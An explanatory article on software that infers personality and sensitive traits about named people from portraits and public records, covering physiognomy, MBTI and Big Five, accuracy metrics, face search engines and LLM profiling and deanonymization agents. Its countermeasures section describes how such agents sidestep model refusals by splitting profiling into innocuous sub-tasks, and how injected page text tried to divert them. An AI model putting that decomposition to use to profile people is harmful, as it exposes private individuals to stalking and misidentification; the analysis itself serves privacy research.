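# Inferring personality and sensitive attributes about named people from photographs and public records

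## What the systems infer, about whom, and how accuracy is measured

Attribute inference is the use of software to work out things about a person that the available data do not state. The input may be a portrait, a name, a few public records or all of these together. The output is an inferred attribute, a claim the person never made, which may concern their personality type, political leaning, sexual orientation, health, body weight or home region. Some inferred attributes are also sensitive attributes, traits such as health, religion or politics whose exposure can do serious harm. A wrong guess about a named person, someone whose identity the user knows or can find from the data, attaches to that individual, unlike a wrong guess about an anonymous face or a statistical group.

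Ilse Varnholt, an invented example, manages a warehouse. Her employer's website shows her portrait. A rowing club's page lists her in the regatta results for women over 40, and the register of companies lists her as director of a small family firm, with her month and year of birth. From these sources, a system might report that she is 43, conscientious and not very agreeable, an ESTJ in the Myers-Briggs scheme, a conservative voter, heterosexual, of normal weight, and from a northern German family. The system can calculate her age from the register, provided the entry belongs to the same Ilse Varnholt. Her family's origin is a guess based on her surname, which serves as a proxy, meaning a feature used in place of another because the two are correlated. None of the three sources states the other attributes, but the system reports them in the same format as her age.

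*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) surveys published methods said to detect sexual orientation, personality, political orientation and autism from still photographs of faces, and notes that companies have turned several such methods into products.

### Recognising, classifying, inferring

People use "facial recognition" loosely for three operations that need keeping apart.

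Recognition connects a face to an identity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the software detects a face in an image and computes a template, or face embedding, which is a list of numbers that comes out similar for pictures of the same person. It then compares that list with others to produce a similarity score. Comparing with one known face, as when a phone unlocks, is verification. Comparing with a whole database is identification, which can work only if the person is already in the database, as *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), explains. A stranger's snapshot from the regatta yields Ilse's name only if the collection the software searches includes a labelled picture of her.

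Classification sorts a face into a visible category, such as an age band, and does not require a name. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) distinguishes classification, which analyses one image, from recognition, which compares two, and describes the underlying technology as entirely different.

Inferring an invisible trait looks to an engineer like any other image classification, except that nobody can check a label such as "conservative voter" by looking at the picture again. *Face evaluation*, a 2025 review of research on first impressions by Todorov, Oh and colleagues, separates attributes that people read *from* a face, such as age and sex, from those they read *into* it, such as trustworthiness. When people rate the same faces repeatedly, researchers can remove random error and analyze the remaining variance in the ratings. For age and masculinity, most of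 that variance is common to all the raters. For trustworthiness, the features of the face account for less than 10% of it, and most of the rest depends on the individual rater.

Official terminology blurs these distinctions. The Congressional Research Service reports that vendors sometimes market analysis tools as recognition tools, and that the US standards agency NIST tested both in one programme until 2023, when it split the programme into separate tracks. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16*, groups hair colour, age, personality traits and political orientation together under biometric categorisation.

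### Physiognomy

Physiognomy is the belief that character shows in the face. Sublime traces it to Babylonian omens. A treatise named *Physiognomics* appeared around 300 BC under Aristotle's name, though most researchers now credit a different author, according to *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* (2021). In 1796 the German physician Franz Joseph Gall turned from the face to bumps on the skull, and American physicians later used his phrenology to justify slavery. In 1877 Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, blended portraits of criminals in the hope of exposing the average criminal face, but the supposed likeness vanished in the blending, according to Goldenfein's *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019). In the same period, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso taught that criminals are born and carry visible marks.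 His work was discredited because it had no valid control groups, according to *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020). The Nazis made skull dimensions, nose shape and eye colour official tools for sorting people by race, a history that Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh discuss alongside present-day image models in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026). Machine learning then revived the question. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) describes four classifiers built on photographs of 1,856 people, half of them convicted criminals, by researchers whose initial "gut feeling" was that modern tools would refute physiognomy. The National Academies now class attempts to determine criminality or sexuality from a face as debunked and as "unethical pseudoscience".

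### Two ways of describing a personality

Inferring personality sounds more respectable than inferring criminality, partly because psychology has real instruments for measuring personality. The standard model is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Languages contain thousands of words for personality, and *Personality Genomics* explains that ratings on many of them are correlated. Anxious people also tend to be fearful, for example, and organised people tend to be hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists used these correlations to shorten the list, and the resulting model has been the field's common taxonomy for over 25 years. Each trait is scored on a continuous scale, so the model describes how extraverted someone is relative to the average rather than sorting people into extraverts and introverts.

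*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality questionnaires, reports that the five-factor structure generally reappeared in a large study across countries, though some items, typically those for openness, fitted less well in samples from South and Southeast Asia and Africa. A system calibrated in one region may therefore rely on a weaker measure of personality in another, however well it analyzes photographs.

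The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people into 16 types, each labeled with four letters. Each letter stands for one side of a pair: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Myers, neither of them a psychologist, based the test on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and had a first version in 1943.

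The MBTI measures some aspects of personality. *Top-Down Influence?* (Theil, Hovy and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) cites a 1989 study by the psychologists McCrae and Costa, which found a correlation of −0.74 between MBTI introversion and Big Five extraversion, and of 0.72 between MBTI intuition and Big Five openness. (A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores move together.) But the same study found no evidence that people fall into two distinct groups on each axis, or into 16 types overall. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a small change of mood can change the letter they are assigned.

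The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, answered this and other objections in a 2018 white paper. It says the MBTI records which preference a person has, not how strong it is, much as one can ask which hand a person favours. But that comparison requires personality to fall into two clusters, as handedness does, and McCrae and Costa did not find such clusters. On stability, the company traces the often-repeated claim that half of people change type within five weeks to a 1979 study of an older version. By its own figures for the later version, 65% of people keep all four letters after four weeks and 93% keep at least three, so about a third change type within a month. The company also says that employers should not use the test for hiring.

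Newer evidence does not resolve the main objection. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 193 studies with 57,170 participants and found good internal consistency, meaning that answers to the questions within each scale tend to agree. But apart from the test's own manual, its sample contained no studies of whether the data support the four-part structure.

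Engineers still use the MBTI, for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who predict MBTI types from faces in *Knowing You at First Glance*, cite its popularity and how easily language models interpret it. Theil and colleagues, who predict the personality of chief executives from their speech, say they used it because their data source lacked Big Five ratings. To their credit, they score each executive by the share of votes for one letter instead of making an either-or choice.

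### What a label is

Those votes matter more than the choice of scheme. A model learns from labeled examples, where the label is the answer counted as correct during training. Labels for a person come in three kinds.

Psychologists usually rely on self-report, in which people fill in a questionnaire about themselves. *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* describes one project in which 86,220 Facebook users did this. People may answer vainly or carelessly, but the answers come from the person concerned.

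Computer scientists call personality as judged by observers "apparent personality". Theil and colleagues took their labels from Personality Database, a website where the public votes on the personality types of celebrities and business leaders. The executives in their sample had between 3 and about 1,800 votes each. Chen and colleagues used the same site to label the 3,092 people in their training set, and they present the result as a model of first impressions from the face alone. But someone voting on a famous actor has presumably seen the films and read the interviews, so the label seems closer to a reputation than to a first impression.

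Recorded facts are entries that an institution keeps, such as a party registration or a criminal conviction. They are the most reliable labels in the sense that anyone with access can verify them, but they document only events. A registration shows which party a person signed up with, perhaps years ago and perhaps only to vote in a primary. Conviction records show what courts decided and omit offenders the police never caught.

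People's own personality ratings agree only partly with ratings by others. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* reports correlations between the two of 0.30 to 0.55 for most traits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, here between 9% and 30%. *Personality Genomics* therefore overstates the agreement when it says that ratings by friends and family "tend to produce similar results" to questionnaires. A model that reproduces one kind of label well may do poorly against the other.

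This is also why no model can show more than its labels contain. Sublime describes training as adjusting a neural network's weights to shrink the gap between its output and the label. When the labels are observers' impressions, the model can at best reproduce those impressions perfectly. If the observers took a square jaw for a sign of coldness, the model will score square jaws as cold, and a test against the same observers' votes will count those scores as correct. A large training set reduces random noise, because careless votes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that the voters share.

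Suppose a model's extraversion scores correlate at 0.5 with strangers' impressions, and those impressions correlate at 0.4 with questionnaire scores. If the model's scores are related to the questionnaire scores only through those impressions, the model's correlation with self-reported extraversion is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation. A paper could accurately report the 0.5, but a reader who took it as the correlation with self-reports would greatly overestimate how well the model predicts them.

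### Four measures

Correlation suits traits with continuous scores. If a model's conscientiousness scores for a rowing club correlate at 0.3 with the members' questionnaires, they account for 9% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. A high correlation can still come from a very small sample. Theil and colleagues report 0.70 for extraversion–introversion and 0.01 for thinking–feeling, from 84 earnings calls (conferences in which executives take analysts' questions) held back for testing. But they had only 32 executives in all and never split one executive's calls between training and testing, so the test set, a tenth of the sample, would cover only three or four people.

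Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture. It is the percentage of randomly drawn pairs of people for which the system correctly identifies who scores higher on the trait. Guessing gives 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, pairwise accuracy equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, so the correlation of 0.3 for Ilse's club corresponds to about 60%, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 67%.

For yes-or-no labels, accuracy is often measured by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. AUC is the chance that a random person who has the label gets a higher score than a random person who lacks it. An AUC of 0.71 for introversion means the system ranks an introvert above an extravert 71 times in 100. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

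Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can't be interpreted without the base rate, which is how common a trait is in the population being judged. If 95% of a club's members do not smoke, a program that calls everyone a non-smoker is 95% accurate. Chen and colleagues' model is right for 63% of people on introversion–extraversion and 77% on sensing–intuition, but its AUCs for the two are close, at 0.71 and 0.74. Their other published scores imply that at least 70% of the 216 people in the test had the same letter on sensing–intuition, so a program that gave everyone that letter would have come within seven percentage points of the model's accuracy. In the study of convicts' faces, half of the sample had convictions. That is far more than in the general population, so the study's accuracy would not carry over to it.

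Skewed base rates also inflate agreement between human judges. On the judging–perceiving axis, the voters who rated Theil and colleagues' executives agreed with each other 91% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.17. Two voters who each pick "judging" nine times in ten, whoever the executive is, will agree 82% of the time. Theil and colleagues treat the low alpha as an artefact of the skew and prefer two other coefficients, which are 0.81 and 0.88 on this axis. They may be right, but with 32 executives, most of them on the same side, it is hard to tell whether the voters were distinguishing between people or just shared an idea of what a boss is like.

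## From a face or a name to a file of public records

Before a system can infer that Ilse Varnholt is conscientious, someone has to establish that she is the woman in the portrait. Someone who starts with a snapshot has to find her name before searching the records, while someone who already has her name can search them directly. Mistaking her identity does more damage than a later error because every attribute the system then infers describes the wrong person.

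### From a face to a name

Face search takes four steps. A detector locates the face, and the software crops and rotates the picture to put the eyes in a standard position. A neural network then computes the face embedding, usually a few hundred numbers that work like coordinates. Next, the software finds the nearest embeddings in a collection of labelled pictures. Finally, it discards any whose similarity score falls below a threshold, the minimum that counts as a match.

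The labels may also be unreliable. In a police collection, the label is a name that an officer typed in, but on the open web it is only the page where the picture appeared, and the searcher has to find the name on that page. If the rowing club posts a photograph of a crew of four with their names underneath, a searcher who correctly matches Ilse's face could still pick one of the three wrong names.

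No threshold avoids both kinds of error. A high threshold misses pictures of Ilse that are ten years old or badly lit, while a low one lets through strangers who resemble her, and more of them as the collection grows. Suppose that at some threshold, pictures of two different people pass as the same person once in a million comparisons. That rate is excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison, but a search makes one comparison for every picture in the collection. If the collection has N strangers and the error rate is f per comparison, the expected number of false matches is N × f, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

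| Strangers in the collection | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, so it understates the risk of a false match for anyone whose sister is in the collection. An operator could bring the bottom row back to one expected false match by raising the threshold until strangers pass only once in a billion comparisons, but the search would then miss more of the genuine pictures.

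How far to trust a match also depends on whether the person is in the collection at all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for this. They wrote it for matching texts to their writers, but it holds for faces as well:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of reported matches that are right, and π is the share of people searched for who are in the collection. Of those people, the search matches a share T correctly and a share M to somebody else. F is the share of people outside the collection for whom the search reports a match.

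Suppose a tourist photographs 1,000 strangers and runs each face through a search that correctly names 90% of the people in its collection (T), gives another 2% of them the wrong name (M), and wrongly names 5% of the people who aren't in it (F). If 500 of the strangers are in the collection, the search names 450 correctly and 35 wrongly, a precision of 93%. If only 20 are in it, the same software at the same threshold names 18 correctly and about 49 wrongly, and precision drops to 27%.

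### Face search engines in late 2026

PimEyes, a search engine for faces, invites people to look for pictures of themselves, but describes the service as available to everyone. It promises to search billions of images in under five seconds with "99.5% Search Accuracy". The figure may mean that the right person appears somewhere in the results 99.5% of the time, but then it doesn't measure how many strangers also appear, or what happens when the person isn't in the collection. It can't mean that 99.5% of comparisons are correct, because one error in 200 would yield five million false matches per billion pictures.

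That omission matters more for FaceCheck.ID, which searches mugshots, sex-offender websites and news pictures of crime suspects alongside social media. The company encourages customers to check people before dating or doing business with them. Most people a customer checks have no mugshot, so π is small for that part of the collection, and a large share of the matches there could be false. Even a correct match may show only that the person was once a suspect.

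The EU has banned some kinds of biometric face database for more than a year. Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), reported in October that PimEyes had continued operating, while the German agency responsible for enforcement avoided public attention.

The collections are themselves a hazard. In August 2026 a researcher found an open database with 9 million images belonging to ClarityCheck, a service for looking people up, according to *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026). The company had promised a "private and secure" image search. It kept 450 gigabytes of faces in storage without a password, at an address anyone could read in the website's code, according to *9 millions de photos exposées* (Bada, 2026).

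### Glasses that recognise people

Smart glasses with a built-in camera let a searcher photograph a face without raising a phone. Two Harvard students riding a train looked at strangers through such glasses and got their names, home addresses and relatives on a phone screen before the next stop. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes the demonstration as a combination of a camera, face-matching software and data-broker sites, each of which the company says is legal on its own. CaraComp sells face recognition, so it has some interest in making the technology look powerful. The anecdote also leaves out how many strangers the glasses misidentified or failed to identify.

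Meta came closer to a mass product. In June 2026, the magazine *WIRED* found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the Meta glasses app, which was on 50 million phones. The feature was apparently meant to identify people in view of the camera. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relays that Meta had added core components as early as January but had not switched the feature on. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code within a day of the *WIRED* story, having earlier said that the software "does not exist".

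According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), NameTag compared faces with profiles stored on the wearer's own phone. By the arithmetic above, a collection that small would produce few false matches, but it could name only the people in it. The Harvard students' version could in principle name anyone whose face appears on the web, but it would produce far more false matches.

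People in front of the camera can't rely on the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. Horne notes that hobbyists have disabled it, and *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the built-in AI can analyze the surroundings without switching it on. By October, regulators in several countries had moved from warnings to restrictions, according to *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was still at the stage of preliminary reflections, though its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) rates the glasses' possible combination with face or voice recognition as a high risk to rights and freedoms in public spaces. Five countries, among them France and Germany, have since asked for a common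 EU position, but the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology expressed confidence in the existing rules, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reported on 2 December.

### From a name to a file

Once a searcher has Ilse's name, they can look her up in several kinds of source. Public registers hold what the law requires, such as her directorship and her month and year of birth, and she can't opt out while she remains a director. Data brokers collect records from many sources and sell them, and people-search sites sell such records one name at a time. Social media add what people post themselves. Casoria and Romano (2026) point out in *Social-HUMINT* that accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok are public by default, while LinkedIn shows more of a profile to closer contacts.

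Employers, schools and clubs also publish a lot about people, usually to promote themselves. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that predicts MBTI types from faces) quotes a Chinese student whose university posted articles about competition winners, with each winner's year, major, class and photograph. When the student objected, a teacher reprimanded them. Years later, a name and a region were enough to find the articles. The student's post about this drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,000 comments, and helplessness was the most prominent feeling in the comments.

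A private detective could always have found this information, but people were protected mostly because the work was tedious. Older software could check many platforms for a username or match fixed patterns such as email addresses, but it produced false hits, and an analyst still had to read the pages and combine them. Language models can read those pages. An agent is a language model with tools, here web search and a page reader, that chooses its next step based on what it has found so far.

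Chen and colleagues built such an agent, IcebergExplorer, to measure how exposed people are, and published an outline of its design. It starts from a full name and a main affiliation, such as a university. In each round, the model writes search queries based on the information gathered so far and scores the result previews for relevance, novelty and likely value. It opens only the promising pages, condenses them, and checks again that they concern the right person. A second model transcribes any text in photographs and looks for clues to places and relationships. The agent then adds, updates or deletes entries in the file, notes what is missing, and starts the next round from there.

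The name comes from the three tiers into which Chen and colleagues sort what such an agent finds:

- *Direct identifiers*, the visible tip, are things that a page states outright, such as an email address or a link to a profile.
- *Contextually inferred information* follows from a single source that doesn't state it. Their example is a blog post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can place the writer in Melbourne and estimate her age.
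- *Aggregated information* appears in no single source and emerges only when the agent combines several of them.

Sixty people rated how invasive each tier would be if a stranger used it, and deeper tiers got higher ratings. They disagreed widely about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all.

### How much of the file is right

Chen and colleagues tried IcebergExplorer on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had consented by email, and checked every fact by hand. They then ran it on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own files. For comparison, human analysts did the same task for the academics.

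| Who searched for whom | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, academics | 96 | 93% | 21 min | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o, academics | 70 | 92% | 5 min | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1, academics | 101 | 79% | 14 min | 3% |
| Human analysts, academics | 15 | 100% | 18 min | – |
| Agent with GPT-4.1, volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 min | 0% |

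The paper's headline result is over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but no single run demonstrates all three. The price comes from the Gemini run, which took 21 minutes. The GPT-4o run was fast and accurate, but the model refused to investigate almost a third of the academics. The run on the volunteers met the accuracy and time figures, but the paper doesn't state its price. Profiling is still inexpensive, and the agent would probably do better today because all these models are now old.

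The "human experts" in the comparison were three doctoral students in computer science, and professional investigators might have done better. The students took about as long as the Gemini run and used slightly more sources (14.6 web addresses per person against 12.8), but collected only a sixth as many facts. So the agent's main advantage seems to be that it writes down more from each page. Part of that is thoroughness, and part may be how facts are counted, since a person who reads a CV notes the career as a whole while the agent lists each post as a separate fact. The students made no mistakes, whereas an average Gemini file contains about seven false statements among its 96.

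All these percentages measure precision, the share of reported facts that are true. Nobody knows how many facts about each person were there to find. Chen and colleagues chose academics because their public footprints are unusually large and tidy, and call the leakage they observed a potential upper bound. The volunteers are closer to ordinary people, but they signed up for a privacy audit and judged the results themselves. That might explain why GPT-4.1's precision in the table is 79% for academics with plentiful records but 92% for volunteers, who presumably have fewer. The volunteers could confirm from memory what an outside checker would have had to leave unconfirmed, or they may have been lenient.

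The team also tested whether the files had practical use by having the volunteers choose between job offers, products and post titles without knowing what information each was based on. The volunteers chose suggestions based on IcebergExplorer's files 70% to 97% of the time over suggestions based on weaker searches or no prior knowledge.

Casoria and Romano asked a similar question with fewer sources and got higher scores. Their pipeline, Social-HUMINT, published in October 2026, merges a person's public Facebook and LinkedIn pages, giving priority to LinkedIn on work and Facebook on private life. It keeps extracted facts separate from inferred attributes. The subjects, 14 cybersecurity professionals, checked their own profiles item by item. The pipeline extracted 711 items correctly, got 15 wrong and missed 25, for a precision of 97.9% and a recall (the share of existing items found) of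 96.6%. The F1 score, an average of the two that drops sharply if either is low, was 97.3%. On the same pages, pattern-matching software scored 28.0% and a conventional program for spotting names and places scored 17.3%. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost $0.14 to $0.18.

The 97.3% measures how faithfully a language model can copy out and sort what people wrote on their own pages. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well the model infers. The inferred attributes included main skills, professional interests, tone of communication and likely career path, but not health, religion or sexual orientation. Participants rated their agreement with these inferences at an average of 4.73 out of 5. People tend to accept general and mildly flattering descriptions of themselves, so a high score for an attribute like "main skills" is weak evidence of insight. Casoria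 and Romano say that independent checks would reduce this bias.

A flattering profile is less likely to score well on the study's third test. For each participant, the pipeline wrote twelve questions, such as which first message they would find most credible, and predicted how they would rank four answers to each. It correctly identified the participant's first choice 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The agreement between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. So the profiles contained some information about how to approach a person, but only a moderate amount. The study had 14 participants, all from the researchers' network, so the exact figures could easily differ in other groups.

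### Two people, one file

A false entry may be invented, outdated, or true of someone else. The last kind is the hardest to notice because the link leads to a real page with the right name on it.

Suppose a second Ilse Varnholt lives 200 kilometres away and appears in an insolvency notice, which gives her name and town but no date of birth. The software building the file must decide whether the notice and the rowing results concern the same woman. Only the name matches, but the different towns don't rule out a match, because people move. If the software accepts the notice, the second town enters the file and becomes a search term in the next round, which turns up more pages about the second Ilse. Each of these agrees with something already in the file, so the wrong identity looks better supported with every round. IcebergExplorer guards against this drift by keeping the original name and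 affiliation in view throughout and by deleting entries that later evidence contradicts, which helps only if such evidence turns up.

A birth year and month may not be enough to distinguish people who share a name. If 100 people in a country have the same name and their births are spread evenly over 80 years, each shares a birth year with about 1.2 of the others on average (99 ÷ 80). Even if the records include the month, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that someone else matches on name, month and year (99 ÷ 960). A rare name like Varnholt makes mix-ups less likely, but it also makes the real person easier to find. People with very common names are somewhat harder to profile, but are more likely to have someone else's record attributed to them.

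Ordinary chatbots can fail badly at this step. Chen and colleagues gave several of them the same names and affiliations and counted a fact as correct only if it was true and belonged to the right person. With web search switched on, DeepSeek V3, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Qwen3 Coder got fewer than 10% of their facts right, while GPT-4o got 71% right, and 92% with extra reasoning. Meta AI's research mode produced 18 facts per person, but fewer than 1% were correct, and only about 1% of its links worked and led to the right person. The counts don't distinguish details about the wrong person from invented ones, but in both cases the user gets a fluent answer about someone with the right name.

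Casoria and Romano largely avoided the problem through their choice of subjects. When given only a name, their software uses the platform's own search, which ranks people close to the searcher's account first. If the searches ran from team members' accounts, participants from the team's network would have been unusually easy to find. Even so, four of the 14 participants (29%) named incorrect data as a weakness.

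Mistaken identity also happens without AI. In 2015 the hacker collective Anonymous published the names of alleged members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the BBC reported that some of those named were innocent.

### From a pseudonym back to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested how well posting under a pseudonym still protects a person's identity. In their first experiment, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess the rest, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25%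 to 52% and precision 72% to 90%.

People who link their account to their CV are not hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They ran a smaller test on real anonymised material, using partly redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The team picked the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. By the team's own judgement, the agent identified nine of them correctly and two wrongly. In the other 22 cases it refused or gave no answer. Nobody can fully verify the nine matches, since the scientists' names were never public. But someone had tried to protect these people's identities, so the result is probably a better guide to the real risk than the 67%.

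To see why the search succeeded, the team rebuilt it in stages that closely resemble face search. A language model extracts identifying details from the posts, the software turns them into an embedding, and a search finds the nearest candidates. A language model then reads the shortlist, weighs the evidence, and assigns a confidence level, a step that face search lacks. The team used this method to look for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 active users. At a threshold where 99% of the reported matches were right, nearest-match search alone found 4.4% of the accounts, while adding the reading step raised the share to 45.1%.

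The size of the collection matters here too, but less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall with the reading step fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000, while recall with nearest-match search alone fell from 48% to 27%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall with the reading step would be about 45% among a million candidates. In a separate experiment on Reddit accounts that they had split in two, they also varied π, the share of people who have a match to find. Even when only one person in 10,000 had a match, a strict enough threshold kept precision at 90% and found about 9% of those who did. An attacker willing to miss most people can therefore be fairly sure of the matches they do make.

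### Why harmless facts add up

Combining facts does two separate things. It narrows down who someone is, and it produces statements that none of the sources contains.

Each fact a person reveals reduces the number of people she could be. Suppose a forum user in a country of 80 million mentions in separate posts that she is a woman, was born in a certain month and year, lives in a town of 100,000, and rows in competitions. Half the population are women, which leaves 40 million. About one in 960 of them was born in that month, which leaves roughly 42,000, and one in 800 of those lives in the town, which leaves 52. If one woman in 500 rows competitively, the expected number of people who fit all four facts is 0.1, so the forum user is very likely the only one. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which is never quite true. But Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known finding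 that a postal code, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

Their study also shows that people become much easier to match as they share more. In one experiment, they took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and tried to match the halves using only the films and what the users wrote about them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users with one film in common between the halves and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

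The second effect is that facts can reveal more together than they do separately. Ilse's club publishes the regatta calendar and the crews. The company register gives the address of the family firm, which is also her home address. A local paper once mentioned that she lives alone. Someone who reads all three can tell which weekends the house is empty, which none of the publishers knew or meant to reveal. For one of Chen and colleagues' volunteers, IcebergExplorer used location tags on posts about cafés and restaurants to infer a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked.

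This makes it hard to say who did anything wrong. Chen and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, according to which privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. The club did nothing improper by posting race results for people who follow rowing, but the results ended up somewhere they do not belong. Sorting facts into public and private would not reveal this problem, because every fact in the example was public.

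### Countermeasures

Chen and colleagues tested two defences against IcebergExplorer, and both failed almost completely. The first was a standing instruction to the language models to refuse tasks that invade privacy. Across four models and four stages of the process, the only refusals came from GPT-4o, which refused 6.88% of the tasks in the final reasoning stage. The second was text that people could place on their own web pages, either to divert a model from its task or to give it false information. It worked in at most 0.23% of attempts.

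The reason is probably how the agent divides up its work. A request for everything about a named person looks suspicious, and one commercial research product, Gemini's, refused every such request in the study. A request to score a search result for relevance or summarise a page looks like office work, and a model that sees only that step has little reason to refuse. Lermen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own method and are pessimistic that AI companies can block it. They suggest that platforms limit automated access to user data and restrict bulk exports, which would at least slow down large-scale searches.

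Chen and colleagues advise people and organisations that publish personal information to strip hidden data from files, to stop linking people's profiles to each other without permission, and to use initials where a full name serves no purpose. In one run, seven of the 49 images the agent collected still carried data from the camera, in some cases including the location. The team did not measure how much these steps would help. They used the agent's reports, which list the source of each fact, to help volunteers ask publishers and platforms to delete the information, and some of the original pages and their copies came down. Outside a study, most people have no such list and no way of knowing which pages a stranger's agent has read.

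## How personality labels are learned from portraits

None of the public records about Ilse Varnholt shows how conscientious she is. Software that scores her conscientiousness from her staff portrait uses a model trained on other people's portraits, each paired with a personality label. Developers have obtained these pairs in two main ways. One team recruited volunteers who filled in a questionnaire and sent in their own photographs. Another took internet users' votes on celebrities' personalities and matched them with existing collections of celebrity pictures.

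### Questionnaires and selfies

For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks. The volunteers received a free report on their Big Five traits but no money. Each answered 75 questions, 15 per trait, and uploaded several photographs. The researchers asked them to look straight at the camera in good light, with a neutral expression, no makeup and nobody else in the picture.

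Of the 25,202 people who answered, 12,447 made it into the final sample, with 31,367 photographs. The team dropped incomplete questionnaires and those with the same answer more than ten times in a row. To catch people who had clicked at random, it generated fake questionnaires from random numbers, fitted a statistical model to distinguish them from real ones, and dropped another 1,618 people whose answers looked like the fakes. Software then removed pictures with no face or several faces, and pictures of celebrities, which some volunteers had presumably uploaded in place of their own. The team removed obviously retouched pictures by hand. Further filters removed pictures with turned heads, visible emotion or low resolution.

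Kachur and colleagues' screening of photographs helped the training but makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. For example, they would have excluded Ilse's staff portrait if she was smiling broadly and the photographer had smoothed her skin.

The method uses two neural networks in sequence. The first takes a small greyscale picture, cropped so that the pupils are always in the same place, and turns it into 128 numbers, a face embedding of the kind that face search uses. The team trained this network on about 2 million photographs from search engines, without any personality data. None of the 128 numbers represents a nameable feature such as a wide jaw.

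The second, smaller network takes the 128 numbers and produces a score for each of the Big Five traits, using the volunteers' questionnaires as training labels. Kachur and colleagues trained it separately for men and women because the sexes differ on average in their faces and in some traits, so a joint network could have gained some accuracy just by recognising a person's sex.

### How closely the scores match the questionnaires

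The team set aside a random tenth of the sample, 505 men and 740 women, for testing. It averaged the scores over each person's photographs and correlated the averages with the questionnaire results.

| Trait | Correlation, men | Correlation, women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

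The ten correlations average 0.24, and all are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the photographs very probably contained some information about the answers. An earlier machine-learning study that Kachur and colleagues cite, based on three-dimensional face scans, found correlations of 0.11 to 0.21 for men and almost none for women. They also cite correlations of −0.01 to 0.29 between people's self-ratings and strangers' ratings of them. The model therefore does about as well as a perceptive stranger, or slightly better. Kachur and colleagues call the correlations modest and say the method can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. It is harder to say what a correlation of this size means for errors about one individual.

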